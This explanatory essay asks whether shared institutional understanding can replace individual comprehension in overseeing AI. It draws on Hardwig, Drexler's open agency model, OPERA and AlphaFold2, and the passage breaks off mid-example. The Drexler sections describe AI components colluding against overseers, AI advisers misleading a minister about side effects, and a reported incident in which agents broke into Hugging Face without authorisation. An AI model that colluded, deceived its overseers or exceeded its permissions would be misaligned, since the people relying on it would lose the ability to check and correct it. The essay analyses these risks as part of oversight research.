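# Collective institutional understanding as an alternative to individual comprehension of AI

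## How people rely on knowledge that no one of them holds

Collective understanding is understanding that belongs to a group or an institution, whether or not any one member has all of it. No single engineer understands every part of a spacecraft, and no physicist can vouch for every step of a large particle experiment. Space agencies and laboratories still build them, check them and correct their mistakes. AI systems now do work that the people in charge of them cannot fully follow, which raises the question of whether people could supervise AI the same way, with each specialist understanding a part.

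### Oversight and the single overseer

Overseeing an AI system means being able to notice when its output or conduct is wrong and have it corrected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how people do this by monitoring the system and intervening when their judgment, an agreed standard or the law calls for it. To intervene, they need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. Several people often share the job. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, a radiologist may correct one patient's report, a system designer may watch for falling accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer may order that the model be retrained. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) explains that under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to understand its limitations, though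 not necessarily all its details, and to override its output or stop it.

Individual comprehension, meaning one person's grasp of a whole system or result, is getting harder partly because AI produces so much. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human help, produce actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. They also quote an Anthropic employee on days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

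Even with unlimited time, a person may be unable to judge the work of a system that is better at the task. Researchers have devised ways for weaker overseers to supervise stronger systems, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a judge, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that these might not scale to superhuman systems. Bodkin and colleagues expect that human reviewers will have too much work to review long before the work becomes too difficult for them to judge.

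Their remedy is an oral examination. Independent auditors pick a piece of AI research, and the people responsible for it must explain it without AI assistance. If they cannot, development of that piece stops until they can. The standard is collective, so each key aspect must be understood by at least one responsible human, but nobody has to understand them all. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field as a whole can, either.

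### Authority, verification, understanding and correction

When people say they "know" or "trust" a result, they may mean any of four things. The painkiller paracetamol (acetaminophen in North America), one of the most widely used medicines in the world, helps illustrate the differences.

A parent who gives a feverish child a medicine because a pharmacist recommended it is accepting the results of clinical trials on authority. The parent has not read the trials and may not know they exist.

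Verification means establishing that the result is correct. Researchers can do this for a drug without knowing how it works, by comparing patients who take it with patients who do not. The results for paracetamol are mixed. In *Paracetamol*, Nicolas, Leoni and colleagues (2026) consider its effect on fever and acute pain established, but report that trials found limited or no benefit in low back pain and osteoarthritis, for which doctors had recommended it for decades.

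Understanding a result means grasping why it holds. Paracetamol is a surprising case in which that understanding is incomplete, because its American package insert states that its precise mechanism "is not established". *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, which quotes the insert, lists at least four candidate mechanisms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug on evidence of safety and some efficacy, with no account of how it works. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the diabetes drug metformin as an example. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classed the mechanism as unclear for 49 of the 583 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023.

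Correction means finding out that an accepted result is wrong and changing what people do about it. After overdoses of paracetamol turned out to be a leading cause of acute liver failure, regulators limited the amount in each dose of some products and strengthened the warnings. But correction can stall even after verification has succeeded. Nicolas and colleagues found that paracetamol remained one of the most prescribed first-line drugs for back pain and osteoarthritis after the disappointing trials. Medicine had earlier largely ignored paracetamol because nineteenth-century investigators wrongly blamed it for harmful effects on the blood. That changed in the late 1940s, when chemists showed that two popular painkillers owed much of their effect to paracetamol, which the body makes from them.

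People overseeing AI have to correct problems as well as observe them. Verification can reveal that something is wrong, but it is less clear how much understanding people also need. Doctors have managed the use of paracetamol for seventy years without a settled explanation of how it works, though knowing a drug's mechanism does help researchers anticipate its side effects.

### Hardwig's argument

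The parent at the pharmacy counter seems to believe without evidence. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that doing so is often rational, although philosophers have traditionally held that a rational person should avoid it.

Hardwig's argument starts from an expert, A, and a layperson, B. A has evidence for a claim, where evidence is anything that counts toward establishing that the claim is true. B has no such evidence but has good reasons to believe that A has carried out the inquiry needed to get it. Hardwig's example is laetrile, a supposed cancer cure. A cancer researcher says it does not work, and a listener who has never seen the studies believes this.

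Hardwig says that the listener's belief is rational even if the listener has done no research, could never learn to do it, and cannot judge or perhaps even follow the researcher's evidence. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known.

Hardwig also does not think that people can escape this dependence by thinking for themselves. Someone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with crude, untested beliefs. A patient can check on a doctor by asking other doctors, but then the patient depends on them too. Hardwig accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can examine the argument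 itself.

Experts rely on other people's knowledge, as laypeople do, for much of their working day. Hardwig reprints the first page of a 1983 physics article with 99 authors, which reported how often a beam of high-energy light produces particles containing a charm quark. William Bugg, one of the authors, told him that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million photographs and some 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither the experimentalists nor the theorists could have built the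 machine.

Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of letters, but the chain is easier to follow with a drug as the example. A factory chemist knows how much paracetamol each tablet contains. A toxicologist knows how much a healthy adult's liver can take in a day. A pharmacist relies on the chemist's figure to work out how much paracetamol is in a day's tablets. A regulator relies on the pharmacist and the toxicologist to conclude that the dose on the label is safe. A customer relies on the regulator. Who in this chain knows that the dose is safe?

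One answer is that nobody knows. Hardwig found this unattractive and left it to any philosopher "courageous enough" to deny that cooperative science yields knowledge. Another is that the regulator and the customer do know, but "vicariously", without holding the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The remaining answer is that the group knows, so its members may say "we know" although none of them may say "I know". In 1985 Hardwig did not choose between vicarious and group knowledge, but he suggested that the group answer may be easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand the claim and possess the evidence for it. The group answer also requires that a group can understand something, which philosophers dispute.

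### Is testimony evidence?

Part of the puzzle depends on Hardwig's argument that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. He argues first that the case that laetrile doesn't work is no stronger after B hears about the studies than it was before. His second ground is that a chain of people citing one another supports nothing unless it ends with someone who has looked at the facts.

Almassi (2007) rejects this step in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, holding that a good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons is itself evidence for what the expert says. Otherwise, as Moretti explains in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, Hardwig's account undermines itself. Experts get much of what they tell the public from other experts, so if testimony is not evidence, they often have no evidence either, and the layperson is wrong to assume that they do.

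Moretti also argues that a pharmacist's recommendation must raise the probability of a claim if three conditions hold: the recommendation makes it more likely that she has good evidence, her having good evidence makes the claim more likely to be true, and the recommendation does not in itself count against the claim. For example, suppose a parent thinks it 95% likely that paracetamol lowers fever if the pharmacist has good evidence for this, and 50% likely if she does not. Before she speaks, the parent gives her a 20% chance of having such evidence, so the overall probability that paracetamol lowers fever is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 59%. If her recommendation raises that 20% to 90%, the overall probability rises to about 90%.

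For an individual listener this seems right, and it avoids the odd conclusion that someone can know something with no evidence at all. But Moretti concedes that Hardwig could mean evidence for the community as a whole, which gains none when one member repeats to another what a third has found. In either case B's reasons are only as good as A's. If the toxicologist never ran the tests, everyone further along the chain is wrong about the drug's safety record, however reasonable they have been.

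### Choosing between experts

Experts also disagree, and then deference alone gives no answer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected that Hardwig makes trust sound blind. A layperson who lacks the expert's reasons may still have other reasons for thinking one expert more credible than a rival, and Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could supply them:

- **The experts' arguments.** Laypeople can seldom judge technical premises, but they can notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not. Quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, since a coached witness can produce them.
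- **Agreement from other experts.** This counts for little if the others are merely repeating what they heard.
- **Appraisals by other experts**, including degrees and professional licences. These depend on the judgment of whoever awards them.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to see.
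- **Track records.** Goldman thinks these may be the best evidence of all, where laypeople can get them.

Goldman argues that a second expert's support should raise a layperson's confidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a follower agrees with a leader 80% of the time whether the leader is right or wrong, the follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the leader is right by 0.8/0.8, or 1, and so adds no evidence. Agreement from an expert who looked at separate data, and who would agree with a correct colleague 90% of the time but a mistaken one 30% of the time, would triple the odds. The philosopher Coady replies that the principle behind Goldman's argument does not hold in general, but accepts that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea.

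Track records work because some claims that only an expert can assess today become easy for anyone to check later. Predicting an eclipse takes training, but anyone can see whether it happens. With a drug, a layperson can check only part of what matters. A parent can see a child's fever fall, but not whether it would have fallen as fast without the tablet, or whether years of tablets are harming the child's kidneys.

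### What peer review checks

Scientists use peer review to judge claims before others rely on them. A journal's editor sends a manuscript to specialists in the subject, usually two or three, who are mostly unpaid and often anonymous. They consider whether the methods suit the question, whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the authors have overlooked earlier work. They then recommend that the editor accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes, and the editor decides. Goldman notes that since 1993 American federal judges have used peer review as one criterion for deciding whether to admit scientific testimony.

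Reviewers normally work from the manuscript. For a trial of paracetamol, they would not treat new patients, visit the clinic or compare the reported figures with medical records, and many would not rerun the statistics. They assume that the authors did what they say they did, and they take most of the cited studies as given. Later research does not automatically check what reviewers leave unchecked because, as Hardwig observes, scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and "something seems fishy about it". He thinks the exposure of a fraud alarms researchers so much because it reminds them how much of their own work rests on work they never checked. Peer review therefore verifies a paper only in part, and everyone who later relies on the paper takes the reviewers' verdict largely on authority. Researchers have measured how well peer review catches errors.

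Relying on knowledge that no one person holds depends on the division of cognitive labour, in which members of a community work on different problems, use different methods and have different expertise. This lets the community learn more than any member could, but it also makes each member depend on the others.

Hardwig's chains are sound only if they end with someone who holds the evidence. In 1985 he could assume this was a person, but with AI that assumption is no longer safe. Can people oversee AI through understanding that is spread across many of them, when no one grasps the whole? And does that understanding last once AI does the work of the specialists who used to supply it?

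## The case for overseeing AI through institutions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has made a detailed case that people can oversee AI through institutions. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he argues against giving an important task to a single AI system that sets its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out. He would divide the task among many systems with different jobs, much as companies and governments divide work among employees, and leave the main choices to people.

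### The open agency model

According to Drexler, much of the worry about advanced AI assumes a "unitary agent", one powerful system with its own goals and possibly secret plans, which people would have to confront. In an open agency, people state a goal, several AI systems propose ways to reach it, and other systems criticise the proposals. People then choose among the proposals. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while monitors report on the results and people revise the plan. *Decomposing Agency* similarly argues that separate components can supply what agents in general need, including goals, planning, awareness of the situation and a means of acting.

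One very capable AI could in principle fill several or all of the roles in the institutional model. In *Role Architectures*, Drexler argues that people might as well use separate roles anyway for the extra transparency, since such an AI could also help design and fill them. Two similar roles may need only different instructions to the same AI model, and cross-checks require computing time instead of salaried staff.

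In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (January 2026), Drexler restated the argument by comparing an open agency to the organisations that send spacecraft to the Moon. Some of their teams develop plans, others carry out limited tasks, and managers compare results and change course, although "no single person understands everything". He thinks the same pattern would work with superhuman AI in every role. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a reader who has followed him for over a decade, cautions that he is mainly describing what people could build, not predicting it or quite prescribing it.

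### A vaccine programme, role by role

Suppose a health ministry has 10 million doses of a new vaccine for a country of 30 million people, and six months to give them.

**Proposing plans.** The ministry asks several AI systems for plans that would prevent as many deaths as possible within a fixed budget. One plan starts with the oldest people, another with the worst-hit regions, and a third with schoolchildren because they spread the virus. Officials must understand their goal and what each plan involves, including who gets a dose, where, when and at what cost. They don't need to understand how a system arrived at its plan. Drexler would even let the systems exchange messages that no human can read while they draft and test plans, since engineers also rely on calculations that ordinary language cannot express. But the finished plan must be clear, and he thinks people should be ready to reject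 one that is poorly explained.

Other AI systems look for flaws in the plans. One points out that the plan to vaccinate schoolchildren works only if the vaccine stops people from passing on the virus, whereas the trials measured only whether it stopped them from falling ill. Another finds that rural clinics lack enough freezers. Drexler gives this work to competing AI critics, but the ministry could send each objection to an official who knows the subject. The epidemiologist would need to be able to judge only the objection about transmission, and the logistics manager only the one about freezers.

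**Choosing.** AI systems explain the options, and the minister decides. She needs to understand the trade-offs, such as how many more deaths in cities the country would accept to reach remote villages sooner, but not how the vaccine works. She also needs advice that is not designed to manipulate her, and Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes a way to get it.

The proposal depends on what developers reward. Suppose plan A would save 1,000 lives if the minister adopted it, and an honest description gives it a 50% chance of adoption. Plan B would save 800 lives, but playing down its side effects would raise its chance of adoption to 90%. A system rewarded for lives saved would promote plan B, because its expected saving is 720 lives (0.9 × 800), compared with 500 for plan A (0.5 × 1,000). If the reward instead depends on how many lives a plan would save assuming the minister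 accepts it, plan A scores higher, and the system gains nothing by misleading her. Drexler accepts that competition between developers could still favour advice that is merely appealing.

Specialised AI systems carry out the plan through tasks with set limits. For example, a system might be told to book refrigerated lorries for one region in March for no more than $2 million. The regional manager must know what the system may do and how to stop it, but does not need to understand how it calculates routes. Drexler argues that limits like these also make AI safer. A system with an open-ended goal may have reason to gather money and power, whereas a system that has to finish a small job on time has reason to use as few resources as possible.

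Separate systems monitor stocks, spending and side effects and report to people, who must understand the figures well enough to know when to worry. If 2 in every 100,000 people normally develop a nerve disorder each month, about 20 of the first million people vaccinated will develop it within a month by chance. Twenty reports would be no cause for alarm, but 60 would justify an investigation.

The original plan should include rules for revising it. If the investigation finds that the vaccine is causing the disorder in young adults, the ministry can give them another vaccine and continue vaccinating everyone else as planned. The people making that change must understand what went wrong and which parts of the plan depend on it.

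Patients, doctors, regulators and legislatures also have a say in medicine, and Drexler counts this oversight as part of the task. He distinguishes *participating* in a process, which can slow it down, from *guiding* or *monitoring* it from outside, which need not. He uses this distinction to argue that people could safely let basic AI research run at full speed. He thinks programmes that act directly on the world, like this one, will often need much more human involvement.

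### Trust in the structure

Drexler's central claim is that an arrangement like this can be trustworthy even if no single component is. It is reliable because the roles check one another, much as a bank can handle money safely without assuming that every cashier is honest. He requires only that the AI systems usually do roughly what people intend, and expects them to occasionally make serious mistakes.

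Several critics could catch flaws that one would miss. Suppose each of three critics misses 20% of the serious flaws in vaccine plans. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of the flaws (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But critics built on similar models may miss the same flaws, and then the third adds much less. Drexler also wants people to introduce plans gradually, so that a flaw the critics miss harms one region before it can harm all of them.

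Drexler's proposal requires less understanding from people than the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. People need to understand the plan and its results, but they can leave much of the reasoning in between to machines. Some of Hardwig's chains would then end with an AI system instead of a person.

### Particle physics as a precedent

Large particle-physics experiments may be a better precedent than spacecraft, because they produce claims that other people must decide whether to believe. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, have roughly 3,000 scientific authors each. Their joint 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson had 5,154 authors, more than 50 times the size of Hardwig's team of 99.

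The members divide the work on the detector and then the analysis of its data. Some groups build and maintain one part of the detector, such as the chambers that record particles called muons. Others calibrate the energy measurements or write the software that decides, within a fraction of a second, which collisions to keep. A much smaller team then relies on this work to look for a specific particle. New members usually spend months on technical work for the experiment before they can become authors.

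Internal review begins long before a journal receives the paper. The team writes up its analysis for colleagues in far more detail than in the published article. When searching for a new particle, the team often settles its methods before looking at the data in which the particle might appear, so that nobody can adjust them to get the answer they want. A small board of members from outside the team questions the analysis, and then the draft goes to the whole collaboration for comment. These reviewers can ask to see the data and the code, which a journal's referees rarely do.

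A smaller collaboration, OPERA, shows how such a system can go wrong and recover. Its roughly 160 physicists used a detector at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy to study neutrinos, particles that CERN could send there through 730 kilometres of rock because they so rarely interact with matter. In September 2011 OPERA reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, which should be impossible according to Einstein's theory of relativity. After months of looking for a mistake, the team released the result and asked other physicists to examine it, though some members declined to sign the paper.

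One suspected source of error was the length of the neutrino pulses. Each lasted about 10,000 nanoseconds, so OPERA had to work out a 60-nanosecond difference statistically from thousands of neutrinos. CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses, and OPERA timed 20 neutrinos individually. They also seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early. The new test ruled out pulse length as the cause, but it relied on the same clock.

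That winter the team discovered that its clock was wrong because a fibre-optic cable carrying the GPS time signal was not properly plugged in. The signal arrived about 73 nanoseconds late, so the clock ran behind and the neutrinos appeared to be early. Another fault in the timing system had shifted the result by about 15 nanoseconds in the opposite direction. A neighbouring detector, LVD, provided independent evidence. Some particles from space had passed through both detectors, and their recorded times showed that OPERA's clock had been wrong since 2008. Two of OPERA's leaders resigned in March 2012. By June, four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA itself, had found that neutrinos travel no faster than light.

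The correction took about nine months, and nobody had to understand the whole experiment to make it. But physicists had an unusually strong reason to look for a mistake, because the result contradicted one of the best-tested theories in science. The cable had been loose for about three years by then, and might have stayed loose if the neutrinos had arrived on time. OPERA also had people who understood its clock, while an open agency might have no one who understands some of its parts.

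### Could the components collude?

If the proposers, critics and monitors are all AI systems, they might cooperate against the people they are supposed to help. Drexler replies most fully in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts a chapter of his 2019 report. He argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is also easier if it can succeed without every system taking part, and if all the systems know that these conditions hold. Designers can make collusion harder by using many different systems with conflicting aims, restricting communication between them, and giving each a separate task with no memory of earlier ones.

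In the vaccine programme, an AI system could hide a danger in its plan only if every critic kept quiet. If each of 20 critics independently had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them would do so is about 12%.

The usual response is that AI systems would not decide independently whether to collude. Systems much more intelligent than people might each work out that they would all do better by cooperating, perhaps without communicating. Drexler replies that rejecting such a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem", and that deliberately making AI systems diverse can almost guarantee that they fail to align with one another. This is a good answer to the claim that collusion is inevitable, but a health ministry also has to know whether the AI systems it uses as critics are colluding.

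Drexler's arguments are also in tension. The open agency model allows one AI to fill every role, which keeps costs down, but his defence against collusion depends on the systems being different. Copies of one model with different instructions have the same training, so they may share any flaws or aims that came from it.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed that AI agents can combine their efforts when nobody intended them to. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing AI Futures* that agents can build on one another's discoveries in ways their operators neither expected nor authorised. Drexler's design would set some agents to watch and criticise the others, and the incident does not refute it. But his restrictions protect people only if someone verifies that they work.

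### Who judges the critics?

An AI critic can also be wrong or dishonest. Drexler proposes using several, since any one of them might expose a deception, and favouring plans whose explanations survive their scrutiny. People must still decide which critic to believe, like Goldman's layperson listening to two experts. If critics disagree about whether a clinic has a freezer, the ministry can easily settle the dispute by sending someone to look, but it is much harder to judge between two forecasts of how the virus will spread, especially before the vaccinations begin.

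One commenter on *The Open Agency Model* objected that even a clear plan might be deceptive, so people would also need to examine the AI's internal processes as it produced the plan. Drexler supports research on the inner workings of AI, but considers it unwise to rely on being able to decode the messages that AI systems send one another. He relies more on people inspecting the concrete actions that a plan must eventually lead to. This works best when a single action would reveal the harm, such as sending a vaccine to a clinic without a freezer. Inspecting actions one at a time may not reveal harm that comes from a combination of many harmless-looking actions.

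### Who understands how the parts fit?

The same commenter argued that someone would still have to interpret the whole system even if every component were easy to understand. Companies full of decent people can still behave badly, and organisations can be very hard to steer towards new goals. Failures often occur at the connections between parts, as OPERA's did at a loose connector.

Drexler comes closest to a reply in *Role Architectures*, where he suggests that AI can help design the roles and the flow of work between them. That might improve the design, but people would then rely on AI for the structure that was meant to let them manage without trusting it. His spacecraft example suggests a more convincing answer. Space agencies employ systems engineers, whose job is to know what each part needs from the others, even though they could not build most of the parts themselves. The vaccine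 programme would need someone similar, who knew that changing the type of vaccine would affect the freezers, the lorries and the timing of second doses.

### Can people choose well without understanding?

Drexler would leave strategic choices to people because they usually have time to make them. He expects militaries and financial traders to hand split-second decisions to AI, but sees little reason for anyone to give up control over long-term strategy, since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. If time is short, he says, a decision-maker could glance through the options and make "a quick, gut choice".

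A minister who chooses by gut stays formally in charge but may contribute very little to the plan. Another commenter on the 2023 essay argued from information theory that choosing one option from *N* conveys at most log₂*N* bits about what the chooser wants. Even someone who could compare four billion plans would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, while a detailed plan contains thousands of bytes. A minister who picks one of four vaccine plans conveys at most two bits, and the AI systems have settled everything else in the plan.

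The commenter suggested giving repeated feedback instead of making one selection. Drexler's model allows this, because people set the goals at the start and revise the plan as results come in. The minister could say that the first four plans all neglect remote villages and ask for new ones. But she or one of her advisers would first have to notice the neglect, which takes some understanding of the country as well as the plans. Officials who can only rank the options they are given will not know when a better one is missing.

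## Whether tested reliability can replace people who understand

Drexler proposes that people rely on AI systems whose reasoning they cannot follow, provided that other systems and people check the results. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such reliance can be sound. Some hold that every part of shared knowledge needs a responsible person who understands it and whom others can trust. Others hold that tested reliability, meaning a system's record of correct results under testing, can replace that person and justify relying on a system that nobody fully understands.

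### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the way scientists already depend on one another. Her argument has four premises:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check.
2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds to trust those colleagues, and trust makes sense only towards agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
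3. Scientists may depend on an instrument they do not understand if somebody else understands it, answers for it and deserves trust.
4. Many of the AI systems that scientists use are so opaque that nobody understands them well enough to answer for them.

Scientists who base a conclusion on such a system therefore depend on something that they can neither check nor trust, and that no trustworthy person can vouch for. Koskinen calls these systems highly useful and does not ask scientists to stop using them. She concludes that philosophers cannot yet explain how AI-based science fits with the trust that the rest of science depends on. She limits the problem to cases where scientists use the AI's output as evidence. If an AI only suggests a hypothesis and scientists test it by other means, its opacity does no harm.

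Hardwig's 99 physicists were already in the position the argument starts from. Koskinen adds an account of what they need from one another, using a distinction between trust and reliance that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. A person we trust can betray us, but an object we rely on can only disappoint us. A climber whose rope snaps may be angry with the manufacturer, but the rope has not wronged her.

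Some philosophers use "trust" more loosely, so that believing a machine is worth relying on counts as trusting it. Koskinen thinks science needs the stronger kind. Scientists count on their colleagues to be honest, to follow accepted procedures and not to steal ideas. They also count on them to make acceptable value judgments, such as how many false alarms to accept from a cancer test so that it misses fewer tumours.

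Scientists have grounds for this trust because they train one another, review one another's papers and document their work so that others can check it later. But these controls also depend on reviewers being honest and careful, so they reduce the need for trust without removing it.

On this view, people trust an instrument by trusting those who made it. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers and builders. Similarly, a biologist who could not explain how an electron microscope works can trust its designers, because they understand it and can answer for it.

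### What makes AI opaque

Koskinen takes her account of opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements that matter to its result. Most instruments are opaque to most of their users, but a user can learn more or ask someone who knows. A process is *essentially* opaque to people if human limits make it impossible to know all those elements. Humphreys argued in 2009 that scientific simulations had already become too fast and complex for any person or group to follow.

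Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, identify two ways people can fail to follow a computation. They may have no access to the steps, for example because the computer discards them too quickly. Or they may have access but be unable to check them all. A modern processor can perform a trillion steps in a fraction of a second, but checking them at one step per second would take more than 30,000 years.

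Neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, add another difficulty. Each step is simple arithmetic that anyone could check, but checking it does not show what the network has learned to look for. Dividing the work, as OPERA's physicists did, does not help, because a million people could each confirm some of the multiplications without any of them learning why the answer should be right.

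Koskinen illustrates the danger with a small, round, brightly coloured sticker that researchers designed in 2018. When the sticker appears in a photograph, image classifiers label the scene a toaster, whatever else is in view, and it is not entirely clear why. Koskinen says a scientist would probably notice if a classifier mistook a seagull for a toaster, but another equally serious mistake could be much harder to spot.

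### The ways out she rejects

One possible solution is to make AI explainable. Developers can build simpler models that imitate an opaque system and indicate which features of the input seem to have affected its output. Koskinen welcomes this research but points out that nobody can guarantee that such explanations match what the opaque system did. Making the system itself more transparent may make it less useful.

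Koskinen also considers three theories of how people and instruments work together. In one of them, Ronald Giere treated the Hubble Space Telescope as part of a large system of people and machines that produces knowledge, but held that only the people are agents. That works for a telescope, since somebody is responsible for making sure each piece of equipment functions. Nobody can fully do this for an opaque AI, and Koskinen thinks the AI becomes a "quasi-agent", which scientists depend on as they would on a colleague but which cannot take responsibility.

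Palermos and Pritchard accept that a person and an instrument can together form a single extended agent. The person need not watch the instrument constantly, but must be able to respond if something goes wrong. Koskinen uses the seagull and the toaster to argue that this fails, because a scientist can respond to absurd errors but not to plausible ones.

Andy Clark argues that people need not monitor a tool that has become part of their thinking, because they do not monitor their own memory. Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life. Historians question recollections because they know how memory fails. A scientist can have an idea for reasons she does not understand, but she must then justify it with evidence that others can examine. A scientist who relies on an opaque AI may have no such independent justification to give.

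### Can people answer for what they do not understand?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that science needs trust between responsible people, but denies that opaque AI destroys that trust. He first observes that many AI models used in science are transparent, and that simple models often match complex ones when the data are well organised. This narrows the problem but helps little with the most capable systems, which people most need to oversee.

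Peters's main objection is that "taking responsibility" for a system is ambiguous. It might require a full understanding of how the system works internally, or only the ability to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Peters thinks Koskinen needs the stricter meaning and that it is untenable. Parents are commonly liable for the damage their three-year-old causes, even though they do not fully understand why he acts as he does and his brain is more complex than any existing AI. Scientists do not have full access to their own thinking either. If responsibility required it, nobody, including the scientist, could take responsibility for a scientist's conclusions.

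Peters also warns that Koskinen's view could let AI companies blame opacity for harm that resulted from their own choices.

The example of the child does not fully support Peters's argument. Parents may have to pay for a broken window, but their liability gives nobody a reason to believe what the child says. Koskinen made a similar distinction in her reply, which Peters quotes in his next paper. She wrote that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for an opaque system but unable to take *informed* responsibility for its results. If a researcher sorts a large body of data into categories, somebody must be able to explain on request why an individual item was put in its category. Otherwise, colleagues cannot tell whether the value judgments behind the sorting were acceptable.

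In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters replies that people cannot meet this standard either. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques she noticed, describe her training on thousands of scans and cite her accurate record, but she cannot guarantee that nothing else influenced her. Peters argues that an AI system with good explanation tools could offer the same kinds of reasons.

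One such tool, LIME, might list a patient's sneezing and headache as the main reasons a model diagnosed flu. Developers can then test this explanation by removing the headache from the input to see whether the diagnosis changes. They can also compare explanations from several tools. Peters accepts that some uncertainty would remain and suggests that trust, like uncertainty, should come in degrees. He also says that reliability alone is not enough, and that developers should, for instance, work with scientists in the field and make sure the explanations are sufficiently faithful to the model.

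Peters is right that full transparency is too much to ask. But he bases part of his case for the neuroradiologist on her record, which exists only because people can check her diagnoses, for example by examining the brains of patients who have died. Without such checks, her years of practice would show that she was experienced, but not that she was accurate.

### AlphaFold2 as a counterexample

The most direct challenge to Koskinen comes from biology. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring this shape in the laboratory is slow and expensive, but AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts it from the amino acid sequence. Nobody can fully explain how AlphaFold2 arrives at each prediction.

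Ortmann (2025) argues in *Of Opaque Oracles* that scientists can soundly rely on AlphaFold2 without trusting anyone to understand everything it has learned. They need compelling test evidence that it is reliable for a given use, and they need to be able to trust the researchers to have run those tests properly.

CASP, a competition held every two years, gave AlphaFold2 an unusually good test. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not yet made public. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predictions, which independent assessors compare with the measurements. In 2020 AlphaFold2's median score was about 92 out of 100. Researchers informally regard a score of 90 as comparable to laboratory measurement.

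Under Ortmann's argument, biologists trust the people who run the test instead of people who understand the network. If an organiser had leaked the measured shapes, AlphaFold2's score would have been worthless, so biologists still depend on the honesty of people whose work they have not checked. But those people need to understand only the measurements and the scoring, not how the network works. Doctors rely on paracetamol for fever in much the same way, trusting the people who tested it without needing to know exactly how it works.

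### What makes a process reliable

Durán and Formanek had already offered a general theory of this kind, called computational reliabilism. They based it on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that people have good reason to hold a belief if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Under computational reliabilism, scientists have good reason to believe a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable in this sense, even if they cannot follow its steps.

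Scientists therefore have to find evidence of reliability outside the computation. Durán and Formanek list four sources:

- tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements
- agreement between models built in different ways
- the history of successes and failures with similar techniques
- the knowledge of experts, which they consider weak evidence on its own because it can be idiosyncratic

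Each source must itself be reliable, so the theory produces a chain in which one reliable method is used to show that another is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

In her original paper, Koskinen agrees that this theory describes how scientists use opaque AI, but objects that it treats trust and reliance as the same thing and leaves out responsibility. That objection is weaker against Ortmann, who still has responsible people do the testing.

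A more serious problem is that a system can pass the wrong test. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network classified about 95% correctly. To check that it was not simply memorising photographs, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about the same as guessing.

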